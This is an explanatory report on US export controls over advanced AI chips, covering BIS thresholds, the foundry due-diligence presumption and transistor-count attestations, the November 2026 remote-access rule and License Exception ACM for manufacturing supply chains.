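# Supply-chain tracking and licence exceptions in advanced chip manufacturing

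## Why does making an AI chip involve export licences?

Export controls are laws that restrict the shipment of certain goods, software and technical information to other countries. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls on commercial technology. Its rulebook is the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Since October 2022 the EAR have covered the most powerful processors for training and running AI models, mainly to keep them out of China and the other countries under a US arms embargo (Country Group D:5 in the EAR). The chip rules usually treat Macau the same way.

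Export controls apply when a chip moves, and an AI chip moves many times before it is sold because hardly any company makes one from start to finish. The law that governs a sale to a Chinese cloud company also governs a shipment of unfinished wafers from a Taiwanese factory to a packaging plant. If every such shipment needed its own licence, production would slow down or stop. BIS therefore allows much of this movement under standing permissions, on condition that the companies check their customers, keep count of the chips and report to the government.

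### The route of one chip

Nvidia, the best-known seller of AI processors, designs its chips but has other companies make them. According to NVIDIA's *2026 Annual Report* (2026), the company uses foundries (factories that make circuits on silicon wafers to other firms' designs) such as TSMC of Taiwan and Samsung of South Korea. It buys memory from SK Hynix, Samsung and the American firm Micron. For packaging it uses CoWoS, a TSMC process that places the processor and its stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) side by side on one base. Contract manufacturers such as Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet then assemble, test and package the final products. Most of this supply chain is in Asia, though Nvidia is extending it into the United States and Latin America.

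US law has three names for the movements along such a chain. An export sends an item, or technical data, out of the United States. A reexport sends an item that US law covers from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer changes the item's end user or end use within one foreign country. The table applies these names to a typical route, though the countries vary by product.

| Step | Typical place | Next movement | Legal name |
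|---|---|---|---|
| Design | California | Layout files go to a foundry in Taiwan | Export (of technology) |
| Wafer fabrication | Taiwan | Finished wafers go to another company's packaging plant in Taiwan | In-country transfer |
| Memory supply | South Korea | HBM stacks go to the packaging plant in Taiwan | Reexport |
| Packaging | Taiwan | Packaged processors go to a test house in Malaysia | Reexport |
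| Testing | Malaysia | Processors that pass go to a server factory in Mexico | Reexport |
| Server assembly | Mexico | Servers go to a warehouse in Singapore | Reexport |
| Warehousing | Singapore | Servers go to a buyer in Singapore, or in a third country | In-country transfer, or reexport |

Ownership matters as much as geography. If the foundry packages its own wafers in the building next door, the end user and end use stay the same, so there is usually no transfer. If it sends them to an outside firm, called an OSAT (outsourced semiconductor assembly and test company), the law generally treats the handover as a transfer, even if the wafers travel only a few kilometres. Shipping a server into the United States is an import, not an export, re-export or transfer, but shipping it out again is an export.

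### How US law reaches a chip made in Taiwan

BIS, an American agency, has authority over goods shipped from Taiwan to Malaysia only if they are "subject to the EAR". BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* (2026) applies that phrase to everything inside the United States, everything of US origin wherever it is, and foreign goods with more than a set share of controlled US content. That share is generally 25 per cent of the goods' value, or 10 per cent if they are going to the most heavily sanctioned countries. An AI processor from a Taiwanese foundry might fall outside all of these categories, but it is usually still subject to the EAR under the foreign direct product rule, which covers foreign goods that US technology helped to produce.

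BIS's *Foreign Direct Product Rules Analysis Table* defines a direct product as the immediate product of using a technology or a piece of software. A foreign chip can meet the rule if it is the direct product of specified US technology or software, or if the plant that made it, or a "major component" of that plant, is such a direct product. A major component is any equipment essential to production, including testing equipment. One American-designed etching machine can therefore bring the advanced chips from a whole production line under US law. Leading foundries everywhere depend on American machines for etching, deposition and inspection, so in practice the rule covers nearly every advanced AI chip outside China's own supply chain.

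The rule for AI chips also has a destination test. Until January 2025, the test covered only chips bound for listed groups of countries. BIS then replaced the list with "worldwide". *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, notes that BIS kept this wording in its latest rule, of November 2026. A Taiwanese-made AI chip is now subject to the EAR even when it is shipped from one US ally to another.

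An item can be subject to the EAR without needing a licence, and BIS warns against confusing the two. An exporter first establishes that BIS has jurisdiction, then checks the item's classification, destination, end user and end use, because only some combinations require a licence. If a licence is required, the exporter must apply for one or find an exception that applies.

An individual licence is BIS's permission for a particular transaction, with a specified item, quantity, recipient and use. In February 2026, Nvidia obtained one to send small amounts of its H200 processor to specific customers in China. The licence requires each chip to be inspected in the United States before delivery, and the chips incur a 25 per cent tariff when they enter the country. When Nvidia published its annual report, it had earned nothing under this programme and did not yet know whether China would let the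 chips in.

A licence exception is a standing permission to ship without applying for a licence, open to any company that meets the conditions BIS has published. The company decides for itself whether it qualifies and is responsible if it gets this wrong. Officials therefore learn about a shipment only afterwards, from a report or an audit, if they learn about it at all.

### Which chips the controls cover

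BIS keeps a list of controlled goods, in which each entry has a code. The entry for the most powerful AI chips is 3A090.a. As BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) restated it, a chip falls under 3A090.a if it has either

- a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more, or
- a TPP of 1,600 or more together with a performance density of 5.92 or more.

TPP combines a chip's speed with the size of the numbers it works on. It is twice the number of multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions, times the bit length of the operation. Manufacturers already count a multiply-and-add as two operations in their advertised speeds, so a reader can multiply the advertised speed by the bit length to get TPP. Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip's advanced logic silicon in square millimetres.

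Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022, makes a good example. For the server version Nvidia publishes a speed of about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and a die area of 814 square millimetres:

TPP = 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

Performance density = 15,800 ÷ 814 ≈ 19.4

The H100 is more than three times over the limit on both measures. Its TPP is the same when calculated from 8-bit operations, since the chip runs twice as fast on numbers half as long. Nvidia also advertises speeds twice as high for data in which many values are zero, but the legal measure excludes them. BIS set the thresholds just below the older A100, which performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second on a die of 826 square millimetres. That gives it a TPP of 4,992 and a performance density of about 6.0, each a few per cent over the threshold. Nvidia's later B200 has more than twice the TPP of the H100.

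The density test exists because a limit on total performance alone would let through small chips of the same quality, which a buyer could wire together in place of one large processor. Neighbouring entries cover a band of somewhat weaker chips (3A090.b), high-bandwidth memory (3A090.c), and computers and circuit boards that contain the controlled chips (4A090). Because of 4A090, a chip stays under control after a factory has installed it in a server.

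### Why a worldwide licence requirement would stop production

BIS controls aimed at a chipmaker's customers can also disrupt its own development and distribution, as Nvidia found in 2022. On 26 August, the US government told the company that it needed a licence for any further export of the A100 and the forthcoming H100 to China, including Hong Kong, and to Russia. The requirement also covered technology for supporting or developing the chips, according to the company filing that Shacknews reproduced in *NVIDIA (NVDA) exports to China have new U.S. government-imposed license requirements* (2022). Nvidia warned that this could interfere with finishing the H100, which it planned to sell worldwide. A day after that warning became public, the company announced that the government had allowed the exports and in-country transfers it needed for the work, as The National reported in *US permits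 Nvidia to export tech to develop AI chip* (2022). The government also let Nvidia keep filling orders for both chips through its Hong Kong facility until 1 September 2023, according to the later filing in Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Export Rules May Cost Nvidia $400 Million* (2022).

That requirement concerned two countries. In January 2025 BIS issued a rule that would have required a licence for 3A090.a chips to every country in the world. This was the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, or AI Diffusion Rule. The law firm Covington described its structure as three tiers:

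- The United States and 18 allies, among them Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. Companies from these countries could receive chips there under an exception, mainly on the strength of a certificate from the buyer.
- Country Group D:5 and Macau, for which BIS kept its existing presumption that it would refuse a licence.
- All other countries. BIS would normally approve licences for them up to a national total of 790 million TPP for the years 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. A government that gave suitable security assurances could have its total doubled.

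Some buyers in this last group could get chips outside the national total. An exception allowed each buyer up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s. Data-centre operators that passed BIS vetting could install far more, with the limit rising to about 5 billion TPP (some 320,000 H100s) per company in each country by 2027. The rule also introduced the first export controls on model weights, the numbers that training produces. These controls applied to certain advanced models whose developers do not publish the weights.

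A licence requirement of this kind covers every row of the table, because each movement is an export, a reexport or an in-country transfer. The ordinary licensing procedure suits factories badly. BIS wanted each application to include a purchase order or similar contract for the actual volume, but a foundry that sends wafers to a packager may not know who will buy the finished servers. Licences would also generally have lapsed after a year. The national totals would have been another obstacle, because a large server factory in Mexico or Malaysia could have used up its country's three-year total with 50,000 processors bound for American data centres. A shortage of licences at any one plant would have delayed the product everywhere, including in the United States.

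BIS wrote an exception for this problem, License Exception Advanced Compute Manufacturing (ACM). It covers shipments for development, production or storage, provided that companies count the controlled items entering and leaving each facility. Shipments under ACM did not count towards the national totals. BIS described the exception as "intended to minimize the impact of this rule on supply chains". The drawback is that factories and warehouses hold large numbers of controlled chips, and under ACM the government relies on the companies' own records to show where those chips went.

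### The rules from October 2022 to November 2026

- October 2022: BIS began to require a licence for sending advanced AI chips, computers containing them and certain chipmaking equipment to China.
- October 2023: With BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the agency recast entry 3A090 into its simplified paragraphs a and b. It extended the licence requirement to further countries of concern, such as Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam. It also began to require a licence for chips going to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau, wherever in the world the company operates.
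- December 2024: BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) brought in controls on high-bandwidth memory and on more chipmaking equipment and software.
- January 2025: BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule on 15 January. A day later came the foundry due diligence rule, in full BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which presumes that certain advanced logic chips fall under 3A090.a unless the maker shows otherwise.
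- May 2025: Under a new administration, and after protests from industry and allied governments, BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. Companies would have had to start complying that same month.
- January 2026: BIS relaxed its policy on China for one class of chips. It now considers applications case by case, where it used to presume refusal, if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) gave Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as the upper end of that range.
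- November 2026: BIS formally rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule and tightened controls elsewhere.

BIS's latest rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026. (Following an executive order, it uses "super intelligence" where earlier rules used "artificial intelligence".) It removes the worldwide licence requirement and the control on model weights, and restores the narrower country list that applied before. It adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the destinations that need a licence, and gives foundries and packagers fewer ways to overcome the presumption about advanced logic chips. Its main new control is on computing power that customers use remotely. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will supply more than 12 million TPP of computing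 power (about 760 H100s) to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau. BIS considers applications case by case, and exempts commercial recommender systems such as those of online shops and social media companies.

Until then a Chinese company could lawfully rent computing capacity abroad on chips it was not allowed to buy. BIS had concluded in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to the EAR, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The new control keeps most of that position and regulates the hardware. It still applies after the chips are delivered, so a data centre that later takes on Chinese customers and passes the threshold needs a licence at that point. Data centres that share their workload over a network count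 as one, so an operator cannot stay below the threshold by spreading the work over several sites. Operators that already served such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. Morrison Foerster called some of BIS's statements about the legality of those earlier arrangements contestable, and a dispute over them seems likely.

BIS kept License Exception ACM after the rule that created it and the worldwide licence requirement were gone. Some countries on the current licensing list, including Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Vietnam, are also places where the electronics industry packages, tests and assembles its products. Without the exception, many shipments of controlled chips to factories there would need individual licences.

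## When is a chip presumed to be controlled, and how can its maker show otherwise?

Much of what a foundry knows about a design's performance comes from the customer. In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart an Ascend 910B, an AI processor sold by the Chinese company Huawei, and found a die (a single piece of silicon carrying the circuits) that TSMC had made. Since 2020, US rules had barred TSMC from making chips for Huawei without a licence. The die matched one TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer linked to the bitcoin-mining machine maker Bitmain. TSMC stopped shipping to Sophgo and informed the US government. Sophgo denied ever having done business with Huawei, directly or indirectly.

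In March 2025 the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, cited government sources who put the quantity at more than two million dies. Lennart Heim, then at the research organisation RAND, estimated almost three million. Huawei's next processor, the Ascend 910C, uses two such dies, so even the lower figure would be enough for about a million processors. Neither estimate is based on published production records.

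BIS ordered TSMC in November 2024 to stop sending Chinese customers AI chips made with its more advanced processes. In January 2025 it put Sophgo on the Entity List, which names organisations that need a licence to receive goods subject to US export law. The Commerce Department also opened an inquiry into TSMC's part in the affair. Reuters reported in April 2025, citing unnamed sources, that the inquiry could end in a penalty of $1 billion or more.

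### Why BIS stopped relying on the customer's word

BIS had already given foundries some guidance in October 2023, when it published Red Flag 19, a warning sign for any product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. A foundry that received such an order had to assume that a licence was probably necessary and investigate, whatever the customer said about performance. By January 2025 BIS had concluded that chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors could also meet the 3A090 thresholds. Foundries had no guidance on those chips, and a customer could avoid the red flag by ordering one with just under 50 billion transistors.

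Packaging made this harder to detect. A customer could order modest dies from the foundry and then hire a separate company to combine several into one powerful processor. Even a foundry that did its own packaging might not know what it was making, because its contracts could forbid it from examining the design file, and it is difficult to work out a chip's performance from that file anyway.

BIS called the risk of false statements by designers "not hypothetical" and cited persistent attempts to get round the controls through intermediaries and shell companies. These concerns closely fit the case of Sophgo and Huawei, though BIS's explanation of the foundry due diligence rule mentions neither company.

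### The presumption and the three ways to overcome it

The rule covers what BIS calls "applicable advanced logic integrated circuits". These are logic chips made at the 16/14 nanometre node or below, or with non-planar transistors, which rise above the surface of the silicon instead of lying flat like older ones. (A node is a generation of manufacturing technology, and its name no longer matches any one measurement on the chip.) Foundries have made such chips since the mid-2010s, and the definition includes the main processor of almost any recent smartphone.

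When a foundry or an OSAT wants to export, reexport or transfer one of these chips, the rule presumes that the chip falls under 3A090.a and is for data centres. The data-centre presumption matters because BIS exempts chips with a TPP below 4,800 if their makers neither design nor market them for data centres. A company that cannot overcome the presumption must treat the chip as a 3A090.a item and obtain any licence required. The presumption applies only to foundries and OSATs, and not to computers and circuit boards that have their own entries on the control list, so in practice it concerns chips moving from a foundry to a packager or designer.

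There are three ways to overcome it:

- **The designer's statement.** An approved or authorised designer states the chip's TPP and performance density, and the foundry may rely on the figures.
- **The foundry's attestation.** A foundry that packages the chip itself, outside Macau and the D:5 countries, attests that the finished package has fewer transistors than a set limit.
- **The packager's attestation.** An OSAT on BIS's approved list packages the chip and attests to the same thing.

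A designer's statement allows the foundry to classify a chip by its real performance, but it does not necessarily free the chip from control. For example, the figures Nvidia gives TSMC for an H100 confirm that it is a 3A090.a chip.

The limits for the two attestations are as follows, in billions of transistors per finished package.

| Shipment completed | With HBM | Without HBM |
|---|---|---|
| Up to the end of 2026 | 30 | 30 |
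| 2027 | 30 | 35 |
| 2028 | 30 | Not stated, presumably 35 |
| 2029 or later | 30 | 40 |

In its explanation, BIS gives a limit of 35 billion transistors for shipments completed "in 2027" and 40 billion for those "in 2029 or thereafter". Read literally, this would return the limit to 30 billion in 2028, which BIS is very unlikely to have intended. Until the end of 2026, the limit is the same with or without HBM. After that, chips without HBM have a higher limit. Large AI models need very fast access to memory, so a processor without HBM is less useful for training them, while ordinary processors gain transistors with every generation.

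Nobody counts the transistors one by one. The rule defines an "approximated transistor count" for each die:

approximated count = die area × transistors per square millimetre that the process can fit

The packager or foundry then adds up the transistor counts of all the advanced logic dies in the package. By common industry estimates, TSMC's 7-nanometre process fits roughly 90 million transistors into a square millimetre, so a die of about 330 square millimetres reaches the limit of 30 billion. At 16 nanometres the density is nearer 30 million, so the die would have to be about 1,000 square millimetres, which is more than a standard lithography machine can expose at once. A single 16-nanometre die therefore cannot reach the limit, but someone still has to attest that it is below it.

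### Approved and authorised designers

BIS's initial list of approved designers has 33 companies, including Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Apple, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, as well as less obvious ones such as Boeing, Sony and the payments company Block. Its initial list of approved OSATs has 24 companies, including TSMC, Samsung and Intel, which also run foundries.

To join either list, a company sends BIS a request that includes

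- its ownership, subsidiaries and joint ventures, and any ties to governments or armed forces,
- the advanced logic chips it expects to design, package or test, with their performance and intended uses,
- a description of its record-keeping, and a signed undertaking to comply with the rules, and
- its agreement to on-site reviews by US officials.

The End-User Review Committee, which brings together several US agencies, considers the company's compliance history, its relationships with other companies, its ability to prevent diversion and its home country's export controls. Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau are ineligible because BIS believes they could come under heavy pressure to give foundries false information. A company that is refused faces no new licence requirement and may apply again.

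Authorised status is an interim arrangement for designers that BIS has not yet vetted. The designer must be headquartered in Taiwan or in a country in Country Group A:1 or A:5, which are US lists of export-control partners. Neither the designer nor its ultimate parent may be located in Macau or a D:5 country, and the designer must agree to supply the information that the foundry reports to BIS. According to BIS, designers in these places account for the vast majority of foundries' revenue, so most orders could continue without a licence.

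The arrangement was to become stricter on 13 April 2026. A few days before, BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the date to 31 December 2026 to give companies more time to apply and BIS more time to process applications. BIS expected the extension to bring 75 more requests and 20 more approved designers. From the new date, a designer counts as authorised only if it has applied for approved status, and it loses its authorised status 180 days after applying if BIS has not approved it by then. A designer that applies on the last day of 2026 would have until the end of June 2027. The rule does not extend that period if BIS causes the delay.

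### What the foundry reports

A foundry that makes 3A090.a chips, or chips presumed to be 3A090.a, for an authorised designer must report to BIS every quarter under section 743.9 of the EAR. The report gives the designer's name, address and contact person, the names and model numbers of the chips, and the quantity sold to that designer. It is due within 30 days of the quarter's end. The current quarter runs from 1 November 2026 to 31 January 2027.

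The foundry also attaches a customer-vetting form with 21 yes-or-no questions. Some concern signs of a front company: whether the customer lacks a website, whether its telephone code belongs to a different country from its address, and whether company records contradict what it says about its size. Others concern whether it shares senior managers or technical leaders with an organisation on a US government screening list, and whether any company in its ownership chain is headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau. The rest concern the transaction, such as whether a freight forwarder is named as the final destination or the customer is paying more than the market price. Each "yes" is a red flag that the foundry must resolve before going ahead, and it must record how it did so.

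Most of these questions would expose a hastily built shell company. They would be less effective at screening an established design firm with real staff and products, for which the questions about ownership and management matter most. A foundry can answer those only as well as company registers and the customer's own papers allow.

The reports also track chips only as far as their sale to the designer. They leave out approved designers, which include Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and Alphabet, so most of the world's AI chips never appear in them. BIS wanted to see what designers outside its vetted list were ordering. It placed the reporting duty on foundries because only a few companies can make such chips, far fewer than design or package them.

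### What changed in November 2026

The two attestations mainly served small and medium-sized designers that had not obtained approved status, according to 이 (2026), in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, a report in the South Korean trade newspaper ETNews. Since 19 November 2026 many of these designers can no longer use them. The attestations do not count if the designer is located, or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, in

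- a country in Country Group D:1, D:4 or D:5, which are US lists of countries of concern and include China, Russia and Vietnam, or
- Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil.

They can rely only on the designer's statement. None of the five newly added countries is in Group A:1 or A:5, so a company headquartered there cannot be an authorised designer either and must obtain approved status. It has no interim status while it waits for a decision.

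BIS justified the change as a way for the government to oversee companies in certain countries that use advanced factories in third countries. 이 described the target as Chinese investors who set up a disguised company in Southeast Asia, split a design to keep each chip under the transistor limit, and have a Korean or Taiwanese foundry make the chips. Shu (2026), in *Chinese firms tap Singapore-Malaysia model to shed 'Made in China' label*, found that more and more Chinese technology and semiconductor companies were placing their corporate entities in Singapore and their factories in Malaysia. This arrangement is lawful and can have ordinary commercial motives, but it makes it harder for a foundry to tell a Singaporean customer from a Chinese one.

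The change also affects designers with no Chinese connection. *Malaysian chip designers eye new business through Japanese foundry Rapidus* (Tan, October 2026) reported that Malaysian designers had joined the partner network of Rapidus, which is developing a 2-nanometre process. Any logic chip made with that process falls under the presumption. Unless the Malaysian company that designs a chip has approved status, Rapidus may now need a licence to send it the chips.

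Approved status is now less valuable to OSATs. Six of the 24 on the initial list are South Korean: Samsung, Doosan Tesna, LB Semicon, Nepes, SFA Semicon and Steco. They can still package chips for Southeast Asian designers, but their attestations no longer remove the presumption for those customers, who therefore have less reason to choose them. How much business they will lose depends on how many of these designers order chips at 16 nanometres or below, and how quickly BIS approves the designers. The attestations remain useful to designers in allied countries, and may become more so after 31 December, when designers that have not applied for approved status lose their authorisation.

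The rule may still change, since BIS is taking public comments until 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster. The law firm also notes that certain shipments already on their way when the rule took effect have 30 days to arrive under the old terms.

### One chip before and after the change

Suppose an independent company in Singapore that is not on BIS's approved list designs a chip with 25 billion transistors and no HBM. TSMC makes the wafers in Taiwan on a 5-nanometre process, Nepes packages them in South Korea, and the finished chips go to the designer in Singapore.

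| | Before 19 November 2026 | From 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Designer's statement | Not available | Not available |
| Foundry's attestation | Not available, because TSMC does not package the chip | Not available |
| Packager's attestation | Nepes attests to fewer than 30 billion transistors | No longer counts |
| Classification | By the chip's real performance | Presumed 3A090.a |
| Taiwan to South Korea | No licence | Apparently no licence, as South Korea is not on the licensing list |
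| South Korea to Singapore | No licence | Licence required |

The "before" column assumes that the chip's actual performance is below the control thresholds. If Samsung had both made and packaged the chip in South Korea, its attestation would have had the same effect as Nepes's and would also have stopped counting on 19 November.

This result follows from two amendments together, one that disqualifies the packager's attestation and another that adds Singapore to the list of destinations for which 3A090.a chips need a licence. Before November, BIS was not enforcing the worldwide licence requirement, so failing to overcome the presumption would have mattered less for a delivery to Singapore. If the designer now had the finished chips sent to a customer in Japan, the list of destinations alone would not require a licence, even for a 3A090.a item.

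License Exception ACM would not cover the delivery to Singapore, because it applies to 3A090.a chips only if their designer is approved or authorised. The company can apply for approved status or a licence. It could also redesign the chip for an older process with flat transistors, although 25 billion of those would not fit on one die.

### The industry's objections

The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), whose members account for nearly all of the US chip industry's revenue, sent comments to BIS in March 2025. It accepted the need for export controls and did not ask BIS to withdraw the rule. In three of its seven comments on the due diligence measures, the association asked BIS to exempt kinds of chip it considered low-risk.

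The association asked for an exemption for prototypes. Foundries often put several customers' designs on one "multi-project" wafer so that the customers can share the cost, and each customer receives a few hundred dies. Under the rule, every such order needs its own paperwork. Failing a full exemption, the association wanted one limited to 600 bare dies or 10 wafers per customer for each production run. Six hundred dies with the performance of an H100 would have a combined TPP of about 9.5 million, equal to a substantial AI cluster. But an H100 die takes up almost the whole area that a lithography machine exposes at once, so it could not share a wafer in this way. An exemption that limits both die size and quantity would seem to carry little risk. The association also wanted to exempt the test chips that foundries make to check their own processes and get back after packaging.

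Its complaint about timing is harder to answer. A foundry needs the OSAT's attestation before it ships the wafers, when the package does not yet exist. The OSAT can therefore attest only to what it plans to build, using technical details that the foundry has to provide. This makes the attestation closer to a promise than to an inspection result, and the rule's explanation does not provide for a second check once the chip is finished.

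The Semiconductor Industry Association also raised questions about who may attest. It said that only the company that packages a chip can verify its transistor count, yet BIS also admits companies that only test chips to the approved OSAT list. It also asked BIS to confirm that the subsidiaries of approved companies are approved too, wherever they are. This has become more urgent since November 2026, because a designer's location can now disqualify the attestations. Several approved designers have engineering offices in Singapore or Malaysia.

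BIS had argued that the burden would be small. It expected 375 additional licence applications a year and 1,704 other submissions, and estimated that the other submissions would take 385 hours in total. That is less than 15 minutes each, which seems low for paperwork that includes tracing a customer's corporate ownership. The April 2026 amendment changed only the date for designers and included none of the association's requests.

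### How well a transistor count measures computing power

Transistor count alone is a poor guide to performance. The table compares four chips using their makers' published figures and the TPP calculated from those figures.

| Chip | Transistors (billions) | TPP | TPP per billion transistors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple M1 Ultra, for desktop computers | 114 | about 670 | 6 |
| Nvidia L4, for data centres | 36 | about 1,940 | 54 |
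| Nvidia A100, for data centres | 54 | 4,992 | 92 |
| Nvidia H100, for data centres | 80 | about 15,800 | 198 |

The H100 gets more than 30 times as much TPP from each transistor as Apple's chip. An AI processor devotes much of its area to circuits that multiply short numbers, while a desktop processor also has to run an operating system, draw graphics and handle video. TPP per transistor more than doubled from the A100 to the H100, so any fixed limit on transistor count allows more computing power as designs improve.

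The L4 supports BIS's criticism of its own earlier guidance. Its die is 294 square millimetres, giving it a performance density of about 6.6, which puts it within 3A090.a. But Red Flag 19 would not have applied to it, because it has far fewer than 50 billion transistors and no HBM.

The newer limit of 30 billion has the same weakness at a smaller scale. Suppose a designer keeps the H100's performance density of 19.4 and uses a process that fits 140 million transistors into a square millimetre, roughly the figure for TSMC's 5-nanometre generation:

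largest die under the limit = 30 billion ÷ 140 million ≈ 214 square millimetres

TPP = 214 × 19.4 ≈ 4,150

Such a chip falls under 3A090.a if its maker intends it for data centres, because its TPP is well above 1,600 and its performance density is well above 5.92. A foundry or OSAT could still truthfully attest that the chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. This would remove the presumption, but the chip would remain controlled, and a foundry that knew its real performance would still have to comply with the licence requirements.

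By the same calculation, a die with 10 billion transistors would have a TPP of about 1,400, just under the threshold. The industry association had proposed exempting chips with fewer transistors than that, and offered to limit the exemption to chips without HBM or an equivalent. The proposal looks defensible on the H100's figures, though the margin is thin and will disappear as designs improve. The association also asked BIS not to count "dummy" transistors, which do no computing and only help the factory produce an even surface. That would require a different formula, because the present one multiplies area by density regardless of what the transistors do.

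The count is difficult to falsify because the foundry knows which process it used and how large the die is, and does not need to trust the customer on either. BIS chose it for that reason. It works as a first screen, and overestimates do little harm to a company like Apple, which is an approved designer and can state its chip's performance.

The rule adds together all the dies in a package but counts each package separately, so a designer can stay under the limit by splitting a chip across several packages, but not by splitting it into smaller dies within one. Four chips of the kind calculated above would match the TPP of one H100. They would exchange data more slowly than circuits on a single die and would need more power and space, but many AI tasks already run across thousands of separate processors, so a determined buyer might accept these drawbacks. The performance-density test covers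 such chips, but it works only if someone measures their performance.

The November 2026 rule keeps the transistor limits, but designers in the countries where BIS sees the greatest risk can no longer use a transistor count to show that a chip isn't controlled. A Chinese-owned company that hid its ownership and gave an address in Taiwan or Japan could still rely on the count, unless the foundry discovered the real owner.

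## What does the exception for advanced chip manufacturing allow, and what must be tracked?

License Exception ACM, section 740.28 of the EAR, lets companies move controlled chips between factories and warehouses without individual licences. The wording quoted below comes from BIS's *§ 740.28 License Exception Advanced Compute Manufacturing (ACM)* (2025), last updated on 25 February 2025. BIS kept the exception in its rule of November 2026, and its summary of that rule mentions no change to the exception's terms. But the rule amends part 740, which contains all the licence exceptions, so a company relying on ACM should check the current text.

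### Permitted purposes

Paragraph (a) allows shipments for development, for production, and for storage before the goods go to their ultimate end user. The EAR define development as every stage before serial production, including design, prototypes and pilot runs. Production includes manufacture, assembly, inspection and testing. Together these cover nearly every step from chip design to finished server. Repair comes under a separate EAR term, "use", so a plant that refurbishes returned boards would probably need a different permission, such as the exception for servicing and replacement parts (RPL).

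When BIS created ACM, it explained that nobody may use the exception if the ultimate end use is training an AI model, or any other activity unrelated to developing, producing or storing the controlled items. A server factory can presumably run a model for a few hours to check that a machine works, because testing is part of production. Neither the paragraph nor BIS's explanation settles whether a chip designer could use ACM for a large cluster that simulates its next processor. The cluster would operate like any other data centre, but its work would relate to developing a controlled chip.

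The goods must also be bound for customers outside Macau and the D:5 countries, "unless otherwise authorized". That phrase seems to cover chips that BIS has licensed for China, such as Nvidia's H200s. Nvidia could apparently have them packaged and stored under ACM, then deliver them under its licence.

ACM never covers delivery to the customer. To ship a chip from the warehouse to its buyer, the shipper needs a licence or another exception, unless BIS requires no licence for that buyer and destination.

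### Eligible items

Paragraph (b) lists the eligible goods by their control-list codes. They include

- design files and other technology for making the controlled chips, and related software,
- 3A090.a chips, if an approved or authorised designer designed them,
- the weaker chips in 3A090.b and the high-bandwidth memory in 3A090.c,
- boards, servers and other computers containing controlled chips (4A090), and
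- products that BIS lists mainly under another heading, for example because they use encryption, but that also meet the AI-chip thresholds (the ".z" entries).

Chipmaking equipment is not on the list. Despite the exception's name, a foundry cannot receive an etching machine under it.

The designer condition applies to 3A090.a chips and some of the encryption entries, but not to 4A090. Read literally, this makes a processor from an unapproved designer ineligible on its own but eligible once it is mounted on a board. The gap is probably small in practice, because the largest AI chip designers have approved status and an unapproved designer's chip would have to get from the foundry to the board factory before anyone could use the gap.

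After 31 December 2026, the date BIS set in April, designers that have not applied for approved status will no longer count as authorised, so fewer chips will be eligible.

### Private sector end users

The recipient must be a "private sector end user", which paragraph (d) defines as either

- an individual who is not acting for a government, or
- a commercial firm that no government wholly owns or otherwise controls.

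The US government does not count for either purpose. A minority stake is allowed unless it brings control, a term the paragraph does not define. Taiwan's National Development Fund, for example, owns about 6 per cent of TSMC, well short of control.

On a plain reading, GlobalFoundries would not qualify because Mubadala, a sovereign wealth fund of Abu Dhabi, owned about four-fifths of its shares at the start of 2025, although it is an American chipmaker with headquarters in New York State and supplies the US military. Public research institutes also seem to fall outside the definition. Singapore's Institute of Microelectronics, which develops packaging methods, belongs to a government agency, so a company that wanted to send it 3A090.a chips for a joint project would need another permission.

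### The headquarters test

Paragraph (c) excludes shipments to Macau and the D:5 countries. It also excludes shipments elsewhere if the "ultimate consignee" or its ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places.

The EAR generally use "ultimate consignee" for the main party abroad that receives the goods, as opposed to a freight forwarder. For two other exceptions in the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS defined it as the company that owns the goods. The definition matters because packagers often work on wafers that belong to another company. Under the ownership definition, a Chinese-owned packager in Malaysia could receive Nvidia's wafers because Nvidia is American. BIS did not put that definition into section 740.28, and in its explanation BIS applies the headquarters test to the firm that receives the items, so the Chinese-owned packager is ineligible.

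The test depends only on where the company and its ultimate parent are headquartered, not on any owners in between. As worded, it would allow a Mexican server plant owned by a Shenzhen company to pass if that company belonged to a Taiwanese group, because neither the plant's own headquarters nor its ultimate parent's would be in China. A plant in which Chinese investors hold a 40 per cent stake would normally pass too. Under its November 2026 rule, however, BIS expects data centres, foreign foundries and chip exporters to investigate any direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control when they apply the new restriction on remote computing.

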